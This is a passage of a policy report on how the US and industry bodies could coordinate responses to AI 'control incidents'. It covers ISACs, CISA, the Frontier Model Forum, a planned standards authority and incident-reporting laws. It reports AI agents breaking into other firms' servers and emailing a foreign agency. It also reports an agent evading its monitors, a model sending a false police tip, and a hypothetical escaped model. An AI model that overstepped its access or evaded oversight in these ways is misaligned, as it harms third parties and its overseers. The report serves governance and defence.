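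The groups may overstate how much another lapse would affect existing arrangements. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the permanent authority expired, but he thought the uncertainty had discouraged organisations that were new to sharing or wanted to share more. Established members already know each other and have contracts in place. AI developers setting up a new centre would be more like the newcomers, and their lawyers would have to advise them on joining without knowing whether the protections would last the month.

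Firms and agencies could plan together under a separate legal arrangement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006. Committees that advise the US government normally have to meet in public, which makes them a poor place to discuss unfixed weaknesses. CIPAC was exempt from that rule, so companies and officials could meet in private to exchange views and agree on advice. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025.

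In February 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was still developing CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that month that CIPAC's charter had never explicitly mentioned cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the new framework would let CISA set up working groups on particular topics and bring in operators that had no clear place in the old one.

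AI developers fit that description, because the United States does not officially treat AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that called for designating AI as one, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give AI firms access to a range of federal services and an assigned agency to deal with.

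### CISA's exercise and playbook

CISA began running exercises with AI firms before any of these changes. On 13 June 2024 it ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, a four-hour discussion at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 people from agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, talked through how they would respond to an attack on an AI-enabled system. CISA held another exercise that September.

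The lessons went into the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. It sets out what companies should include when they report an AI-related incident or weakness, and how CISA will check the information, pass it on and coordinate with others, but it imposes no duties. It was a sensible beginning because it settled in advance whom to call and what to tell them. However, it dealt with AI systems mainly as targets of attack, and did not prepare anyone for a developer reporting that its own agent had broken into someone else's server.

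It also assumed that CISA would have enough people to handle the calls. The Trump administration has since cut the agency heavily and reorganised its partnership programmes, and Daniel says that CISA now sends fewer alerts. When President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators, CISA had no visible part in it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' warnings that the group could therefore have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA still has some role in AI, since it helped write the October guidance on control incidents.

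The task force has started on some of the same problems. It has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. On 12 November its members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services might report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and what developers should report. The meeting produced no new rule or protection, according to EconoTimes, which drew on Reuters reporting.

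### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The proposal for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan gave the task of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors, and it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology rather than an industry.

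At an industry event on 3 February 2026, Andersen called the proposal "a pre-decisional memo" that was still passing between agencies, with several options open and no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership, and they did not want to copy something that companies already had. Andersen also worried that if the government designed the centre badly, companies might later set up "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

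As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened, and the February update is still the fullest official account of it. Basic questions are unsettled, including who may join, who pays and whether foreign developers can take part. The administration has also created two bodies that bring AI firms and officials together, the task force and a clearinghouse for software flaws. Either could take over part of the centre's work or delay the centre further.

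### Existing centres or a new one?

IT-ISAC argues that the government does not need a new centre for AI. Attackers use AI as they use phishing emails or custom malware, and phishing has no ISAC of its own. Existing centres look at all the threats their members face and can tell them which to address first. They also know their sectors, which matters because the same attack may require different measures in a hospital than in a power station. Officials can already share intelligence about AI threats through existing channels, and IT-ISAC says it has forums for these threats.

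IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and the government's attention. But its argument is convincing for attacks in which someone uses AI as a tool. A hospital under attack needs to know which addresses to block, whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. A new centre would also take time to earn the trust that existing centres have.

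The argument works less well for control incidents, where the AI system itself causes the problem. Other developers would need to know how an agent evaded its monitors, what kind of task it was doing and whether their own models might do the same. A bank or hospital could do little with these details, and a developer would hesitate to send them to a large and varied group of members. Developers would have better reason to discuss them in a small group of firms that have similar models and similar secrets to protect.

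A small group of developers could also meet inside an existing centre. IT-ISAC already runs special interest groups, and one for developers and cloud providers could use the centre's staff, legal agreements and links to other sectors. The National Council of ISACs has considered a cross-sector AI working group, but Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* describes it as a group for discussing how ISACs can use AI responsibly in their own work.

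Some contact between AI developers and ISACs has begun, with the developer acting as a supplier. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first (SC Media, *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*, 2026). The pilot could still be useful in an emergency, because staff on both sides will get to know each other.

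### The June 2026 clearinghouse

President Trump ordered an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in June 2026, but it handles software flaws and was not designed for AI emergencies. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and others. Participation is voluntary. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline.

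Advanced AI models can find weaknesses in software much faster than programmers can fix them. Gold Eagle is supposed to collect these findings, discard duplicates and false alarms, and help software makers and infrastructure operators fix the most dangerous flaws first. It brings together AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and operators of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It receives reports through a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh.

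The Wiley Rein alert stresses that telling Gold Eagle about a flaw is separate from reporting an active incident, which should still go through the usual channels. Had Gold Eagle existed in early July, OpenAI could have used it to pass on the flaw its agents had found in JFrog's software, but it would have been the wrong place to report the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Specialists disagree about whether Gold Eagle is useful even for its own purpose. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that private companies were already doing the job well, and that the government should instead restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing software flaws, saw value in checking reports before they reach overworked programmers. But she said the Pittsburgh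 team did not have the money for enough analysts, and that a single store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. She also doubted the Treasury had the necessary relationships, since researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with the Pittsburgh team and CISA.

Moussouris's last point also applies to an AI-ISAC. Companies give bad news to people they have dealt with before, but the US government has been moving responsibility for AI security between agencies. A developer that built contacts at CISA in 2024 might now need new ones at the Treasury and on the White House task force.

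### Warning others and directing a response

An ISAC could help most in an AI emergency by warning possible victims. A developer that discovers one of its agents attacking banks cannot contact several thousand of them individually, but FS-ISAC can reach its members with one message. An ISAC can also help a developer find the right person at a single organisation. When Anthropic discovered the false tip, it needed a contact in Philadelphia's city government. MS-ISAC serves city governments, so a call to it might have got Anthropic's notice to the police sooner.

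ISACs share information but seldom direct a response. FS-ISAC can advise a bank to disconnect a system but cannot order it to. It has occasionally gone further than advice, as in March 2012, when it joined Microsoft and an electronic payments association in a lawsuit against the operators of the Zeus botnets. A court order allowed the plaintiffs, escorted by US marshals, to seize command servers in Pennsylvania and Illinois. The operation disrupted some of the botnets but required weeks of legal preparation.

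Large firms have sometimes wanted closer cooperation than an ISAC offers. In 2016 eight of the biggest American banks set up a separate centre to study threats that could bring down the financial system and work on them with the government. Energy companies later joined. In 2026 infrastructure operators formed another coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its main goal is to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026). Its founders evidently thought existing arrangements left a gap in crisis planning, even though most of their sectors already had ISACs.

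Anonymity would also be harder to provide for AI developers than for banks. When FS-ISAC reports a break-in at an unnamed member, the victim could be any of thousands of firms. If an AI-ISAC reported that a member's unreleased model had escaped during a security test, the other members could probably guess whose it was. Cloud providers, chip firms and smaller developers would add to the membership, but few of them run such tests. An AI-ISAC would therefore need firm rules about what members may do with a warning whose source they can work out, including whether they may mention it to customers, investors or journalists.

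The hardest gap to close is in sharing information between countries. Most ISACs serve one country, and FS-ISAC, which has members in 75 countries, covers only the financial sector. The 2015 US act also does not cover information that a company shares with a foreign government. It may protect a developer that warns CISA or a competitor about an attack, but it would not have protected OpenAI when it emailed Services Australia. An AI-ISAC that followed the American model would therefore give its members more legal protection for warning each other than for warning a foreign country that their agents had harmed.

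## What does the Frontier Model Forum do, and could it coordinate an emergency response?

The US government's AI-ISAC is still a plan, but six large American AI firms already share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised better technical tests of AI models and a public library of solutions. The Forum is an obvious candidate to connect developers in an emergency because it already has members, legal agreements and a secure channel. But it built that channel to help firms prevent harm, and there is no public evidence that it could organise an emergency response outside working hours.

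### Members, money and governance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, universities and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying.

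Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is not much for an operational network. Keeping one person on duty 168 hours a week takes 4.2 full-time jobs, or five or six people after allowing for holidays and illness. If each cost $200,000 a year, answering calls alone would require at least $1 million, a third of the 2025 revenue. The members could afford many times the current budget, so its size mostly reflects what they have asked the Forum to do.

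So far the Forum's members have mainly asked it for research and guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that developers and philanthropists set up together.

The board has six members, one from each firm. Four have titles in policy or external affairs, and no member's title mentions security operations or incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* records that the founders also said in 2023 they would set up an advisory board with people from a range of backgrounds. The annual report does not mention one.

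Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the Forum to six members. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee in June, lists the same six, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* shows no announcement of a new member since. Members Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the world's three largest cloud providers and also develop models. A warning sent through the Forum could therefore reach firms that can disconnect large numbers of rented machines.

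Many firms that might matter in an emergency do not belong to the Forum. Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer, including Alibaba and Z.ai. The Forum also lacks smaller cloud companies such as Modal, where OpenAI's agents broke into a customer's application.

The membership rules exclude only some of these firms. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer a few months behind the leaders can qualify. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must also publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside research. It must commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

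These conditions are reasonable for a group that writes safety guidance but less suitable for an emergency network. A developer with weak safety procedures may be more likely to cause an emergency, and the other firms would still need to know whom to call there.

### What the information-sharing agreement covers

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which the members' experts and lawyers defined what firms could share and arranged legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic was about to publish several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI released reports on hostile users.

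The agreement covers three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in advanced models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate those models, and members can share who is behind an attack and how it works. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

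Control incidents only partly fit this scheme. An agent that breaks into another company's server is not a "threat" in the agreement's sense, because nobody is attacking the model. But the break-in shows that the agent can carry out cyberattacks without being instructed to, so OpenAI could reasonably have used the third category to tell its rivals how its agents reached Hugging Face. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police is harder to fit under the agreement, which is meant for serious risks to public safety and national security. The tip ended up in a spam folder and posed no such risk, though other developers could have learned from it.

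Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for listed purposes. The Forum published nine in May 2026, including improving safeguards, testing models and fixing flaws in a member's own systems. The list includes incident response, but the description covers preparing for particular threats by identifying procedures and countermeasures.

None of the nine purposes is to warn people outside the Forum. A developer does not need the Forum's permission to tell others about its own incident, but it is less clear whether the firms it tells can pass the information on. If Microsoft learned through the Forum that Anthropic's unreleased model had escaped, the Traffic Light Protocol label on that information would determine whether Microsoft could warn a hospital that rents its computers. Plain amber would allow it. The Forum's agreement might settle the question, but it is not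 among the Forum's publications.

### What members have exchanged

In February 2026, the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. They had also produced guidance on how models should answer "dual-use prompts", which could come from either an attacker or someone with a good reason to ask, and data for testing the results.

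That work could help in an emergency. The members could agree on how to recognise a genuine incident responder, so that the filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigation would not also block a hospital's security team. The Forum has not announced anything like this.

The February update gives no figures, so outsiders do not know how many warnings members sent, how quickly the others received them or whether some firms contributed nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The Forum has since explained more about permitted uses. It has only six members, so if two received warnings but sent none, each of the others would lose two of its five possible sources.

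The Forum also announced plans to extend the agreement by trying voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and by building further secure channels to governments and others "as needed". In May it still described both as future work, and its list of publications shows no launch of either. All the organisations known to have been harmed by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026, including Hugging Face and Services Australia, were non-members, so members could not have used the Forum's channel to warn them.

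#### The copying of members' models

The best-documented use of the channel is detecting attempts to copy members' models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors in breach of the firms' terms of service.

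Meserole explained to Congress that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can acquire many of its abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the weights, anyone can misuse the copy. Sharing records helps companies detect copying because a copier may spread its requests over many accounts and several companies. Each company might see only some busy customers, but the combined records would show a pattern.

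The case shows that competitors will use the Forum to deal with a problem while it is happening, not just to write guidance together. But the circumstances were favourable. All three firms were victims of the same outsiders and stood to lose money if the copying continued, and none had to admit that its own product had harmed somebody. A developer reporting a control incident would have to give its rivals embarrassing information about itself, perhaps including details of an unreleased model. Copying also continues for weeks or months, so a message would still have been useful after a weekend's delay.

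### What the Forum leaves to others

At the NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A developer with a legal duty to report an incident must therefore report it to the authority directly. This separation helps keep members willing to share information, but it also means that a regulator and the other developers could each have only part of the information about an incident.

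The Forum does not claim a role in emergency response either. Its May 2026 brief lists lawyers, forensic specialists and security contractors among the outsiders who might help the affected developer, but it gives no task to the Forum or to rival developers. That works if the incident stays inside one company, but if a model has spread to three other companies' clouds, the developer cannot give those companies' staff orders.

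In the same brief, the Forum recommends building up the ability to respond alongside any duty to report, with named staff, clear procedures and enough capacity for the number and severity of incidents expected. It also recommends using the response teams that organisations already have for other kinds of incident. This advice is sound, and the Forum would have to follow it itself to coordinate emergencies.

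### Comparison with a CSIRT and an ISAC

The table compares the Forum with the computer security response teams (CSIRTs) that belong to FIRST and with sector centres (ISACs) such as the financial industry's FS-ISAC. "Absent" means the Forum's published account of its work shows no sign of the function. "Unknown" means the Forum could have the function without outsiders knowing.

| Function | CSIRTs and ISACs | Frontier Model Forum | Status |
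| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-the-clock contact | FIRST requires an emergency number from each team; FS-ISAC has a 24-hour desk | No published duty desk or emergency contact list | Unknown |
| Authority to convene | Can call on members but rarely compel them | Holds regular expert meetings; no published procedure for an emergency one | Meetings public; emergency procedure unknown |
| Exercises | FIRST runs them for response teams | None in the annual report or list of publications | Absent |
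| Verified membership | Sponsors and a site visit for FIRST; identity checks for FS-ISAC | Published criteria; six members | Public |
| Warnings to non-members | National teams warn their own users; ISACs pass warnings to other sectors | Agreement limited to members; pilot with other developers planned | Absent so far |
| Links to governments | Government teams are full members of FIRST; ISACs exchange warnings with officials | Advises US agencies; channel for threat information planned | Advice public; working channel absent |
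| Outside review | An outside sponsor inspects each new FIRST team; members govern FS-ISAC | Board consists of member firms' staff | Absent |

The Forum could fill some of these gaps quickly. The six firms could exchange emergency contacts in an afternoon, and may already have done so privately. The list would need to include someone at each firm who can stop a model and, at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, someone who can suspend a cloud account. These may not be the people who use the channel now, since the Forum says the agreement brings together the teams working on technical solutions to the three kinds of risk.

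Exercises would take more work, but they would also show whether the phone numbers are right. The Forum's nearest equivalent is a meeting every two months where biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms discuss threats and safeguards. These meetings build trust, but they don't test whether a cloud provider can find a stolen model overnight or whether the person who answers the phone knows what the Forum is.

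A bigger difference from FIRST is that the Forum has no working channel to governments. In FIRST, a ministry's response team and a company's team have the same type of membership. No government can join the Forum under its present criteria, because a member must be able to develop or deploy advanced models. The Forum does have some contact with officials, having joined the US AI Safety Institute's research consortium in 2024 and commented on draft NIST guidance. Its members also have their own voluntary arrangements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But these contacts are all with one country and mostly concern testing and standards.

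Like most bodies in this field, the Forum has no outside review. But in a control incident its members would be responsible for the agent that did the damage, whereas the banks in FS-ISAC are usually the victims of the attacks they report. Governments would therefore have good reason to want someone independent to check what the Forum told them.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

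Three of the Forum's members want to create a separate AI standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

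The firms have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The White House then told the three firms to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

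李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report, gives the fullest public description of the plan. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, accredit independent auditors, and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, which already does such tests, had too few resources, but nobody had decided how to divide the work.

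These functions do not include emergency response. The rules on incident reporting come closest, and they could help considerably if they specified whom a developer must tell and how. The Authority could also require each developer to keep an emergency contact and take part in exercises, and have its accredited auditors check compliance. It would then set the standard for a response network run by someone else.

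It is uncertain whether developers would have to obey the Authority, because the firms have not said what enforcement powers it would have. The comparison with FINRA is weak on this point because US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A private body without that backing could perhaps expel a developer but could not stop the developer from training models.

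The plan has opponents within the industry. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised President Trump against a standards body. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Critics fear that the founders could write rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

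李 adds that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to answer public concern, and that the institution may not solve the problem. As of early December 2026, the three firms have not announced a launch. In September they were still considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not yet approached some of them.

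### Building on the Forum or starting a separate body

Meserole told Congress that working through channels whose members already trust each other would be quicker and more effective than creating new institutions. He was speaking of information channels in general, including the developers' own arrangements with the US government, and he has an obvious interest in the Forum's future. Still, his point about speed is a good one, since the Forum needed about 20 months from its founding to get an agreement signed by six firms that already wanted to cooperate. A new body would have to repeat much of that legal work, including on competition law, and an emergency might happen before it finished.

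The Forum also has a better set of members for this purpose than the planned Authority. The Authority's three founders include only one of the three largest cloud providers, Google, while the Forum includes all three. If a member's unreleased model escaped onto rented computers, the member could use the Forum's channel to alert all three at once. For this kind of incident, the Forum needs a duty list, a rule that lets members pass on urgent warnings, and some practice, none of which requires a new organisation.

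The argument for a separate body is that governments and organizations outside the Forum would have to trust the coordinator. All six of the Forum's members are American companies, and their staff make up the whole board. If one member's AI agent had just broken into an Australian government agency, the responsible minister might not accept that member's trade association to coordinate the response. A power company or hospital might also doubt that the Forum would put its safety ahead of a member's reputation. A coordinator that held the logs and decided whom to warn would need to be independent of the firm that caused the incident. The companies that fought the Conficker worm had a similar worry about one another, so they stored their data at a university.

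A standards body would also have trouble filling that role. If the Standards Authority both audited developers and took their emergency calls, a firm might delay calling for fear of a worse audit. The Forum's warning about mixing information sharing with compulsory reporting applies equally here.

Admitting more members to the Forum would solve only part of the problem. Mistral or xAI could probably join without changing it much. Including Chinese firms would be harder, because the channel's best-known use has been to catch Chinese companies copying members' models. Members would be unlikely to discuss how they detect copying in front of the firms they suspect, and US export rules might forbid some of the exchange. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on those rules even for sharing within the current industry.

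Alibaba's engineers may be the only people who can quickly stop a model running on Alibaba's machines. The Forum could keep its confidential channel for members and use a separate one for emergencies, limited to the facts needed to find and stop a system. Firms that do not trust each other with their research could still use the emergency channel to exchange a server address and a telephone number. Someone other than the Forum would probably have to run it, because a Chinese company has little reason to register its emergency contacts with an association of its American competitors.

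## What have AI firms promised, or been required, to do when something goes wrong?

The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in compulsory reporting, so each member has to work out what it owes and to whom. A firm might have to take part in exercises before an incident and, after one, tell a government, warn the victims, tell other firms or help contain the damage. The laws written for advanced AI focus on reporting to governments. Almost everything else depends on promises and guidance that carry no penalties of their own.

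### From Seoul to the White House

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, including Nvidia. The signatories came from the United States, China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, a wider range than in any later agreement. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. They also agreed to work toward sharing information, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish.

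The commitments did not cover whom to call during an incident. METR had counted 12 firms with published frameworks by the end of 2025, so a sizeable minority of the signatories had not kept the main promise. But California and the European Union later built the idea of a published framework into their rules, and it may also be useful in China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that Chinese authorities were still developing concrete ways to prevent AI emergencies and warn of them. It suggested frameworks of this kind as a model, with tests before release and planned measures for each level of danger.

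The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four points as layers of control. A firm should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and see that the firm fixes any problems.

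Under these four points, a company's senior staff and perhaps its auditor would learn of an incident, but the company would not have to tell a government, a victim or a competitor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could come to use those meetings to discuss incidents. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three largest clouds, are not among the six signatories.

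After Anthropic's disclosures in early October, the White House task force demanded that firms disclose incidents immediately and planned a process for receiving their reports, Curi and colleagues reported. The task force's November meeting on reporting ended without a new rule. "Immediately" could mean when a monitor raises an alert or when the firm has worked out what happened, which may be days later. Even if a firm told the US government at once, a victim abroad would still need someone in that government to pass the news on.

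### The ten practices of October 2026

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are the only US instrument that covers both victims and governments. They include coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10).

The agencies also want firms to prepare for these steps by defining what counts as a control incident or a near-miss, building ways to stop an agent quickly, and running drills that cover reporting as well as containment. They also want firms to create a channel for outsiders to report an incident or send information about one. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July to send the OpenAI server address it had found directly to people who knew which tests OpenAI was running.

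Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which firms test AI models. The document also calls on executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. This advice addresses a real failure, since OpenAI's leaders restarted their security tests on 7 July without knowing about the agents' message board.

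The practices are voluntary and written mainly for firms that train or test agents, but in its announcement the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt them. The agencies left a common severity score for future work, so two firms could rate the same event differently, and one might notify the government while the other told nobody.

Who should do what is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent on 2 November, lists information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need work. More than 400 people discussed these subjects at the agency's workshop in May.

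Japan's AI Safety Institute has written guidance for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems. The institute assumes that incidents are inevitable, and asks whether an organisation can observe what its AI system is doing and contain it. This matters, it says, because an operator who cannot tell how far a problem has spread may suspend far more than necessary.

### What firms have written for themselves

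Firms' own safety frameworks mostly cover assessing a model's capabilities before release, and treat incidents more briefly. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to prepare procedures for the theft of a model's weights and for severe jailbreaks, including restricting access to a model in an emergency, and to test those procedures in exercises. These commitments concerned Anthropic's own readiness and did not extend to drills with cloud providers or governments.

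Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said the company would "aim to" inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company might also tell other organisations. This provision applied only to dangerous abilities, so it would not have covered an agent that filled in a police form by mistake.

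The framework xAI published in 2025 came closest to an emergency plan. It listed steps the company "may" take if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, including loss of control, but left the decision to xAI. The steps were to notify and work with law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, and temporarily shut the system down.

How a firm organises its staff during a crisis can matter as much as its framework. In slides for NIST's workshop, Google describes a central hub that holds all the information about a critical incident, keeps one authoritative document up to date, organises the response, and notifies executives and "key stakeholders". Google's list of emerging risks includes an agent that draws a wrong conclusion and acts on it. OpenAI's new protocol, written after the July breach, also covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate". Such wording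 allows a firm to notify a victim or a foreign ministry, but neither could use it to force the firm to do so.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from 21 October 2026, OpenAI also asks governments to require developers, inference providers (services that host and run AI models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The blueprint calls for using the lessons of recent incidents to strengthen monitoring and incident response. OpenAI wants governments to give defenders access to advanced AI and help pay for better cyber defences.

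The principle that each party secures what it controls is sensible, because that party can usually act fastest. It also suits OpenAI, since it would make a company like Hugging Face partly responsible for keeping OpenAI's agents out. But it does not settle what a developer owes the owner of a system once its agent is inside. The owner may need the developer's logs and help from its engineers, and a duty to secure its own machines would not require the developer to provide either.

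### Laws that require a report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. They must report to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities as appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

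A code of practice from July 2025 turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the firm learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

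The developer then sends updates while the incident remains open, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Developers must report incidents whether or not they sign the voluntary code, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

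OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The brief's summary gives no date for the notification. If the five-day limit applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the first report was due by 25 July. The limit may not have applied, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal one and the Act mainly concerns models that firms put on the market.

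California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework covering how they identify and respond to such incidents, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

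Few of the events of 2026 would meet California's definition. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last trigger doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold.

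New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers of advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reports will go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a firm's emergency procedures exist and work, which an incident report cannot establish.

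These deadlines suit oversight better than emergency response. A regulator can learn a lot from a report that arrives after three days, but a power company under attack needs a phone call within minutes.

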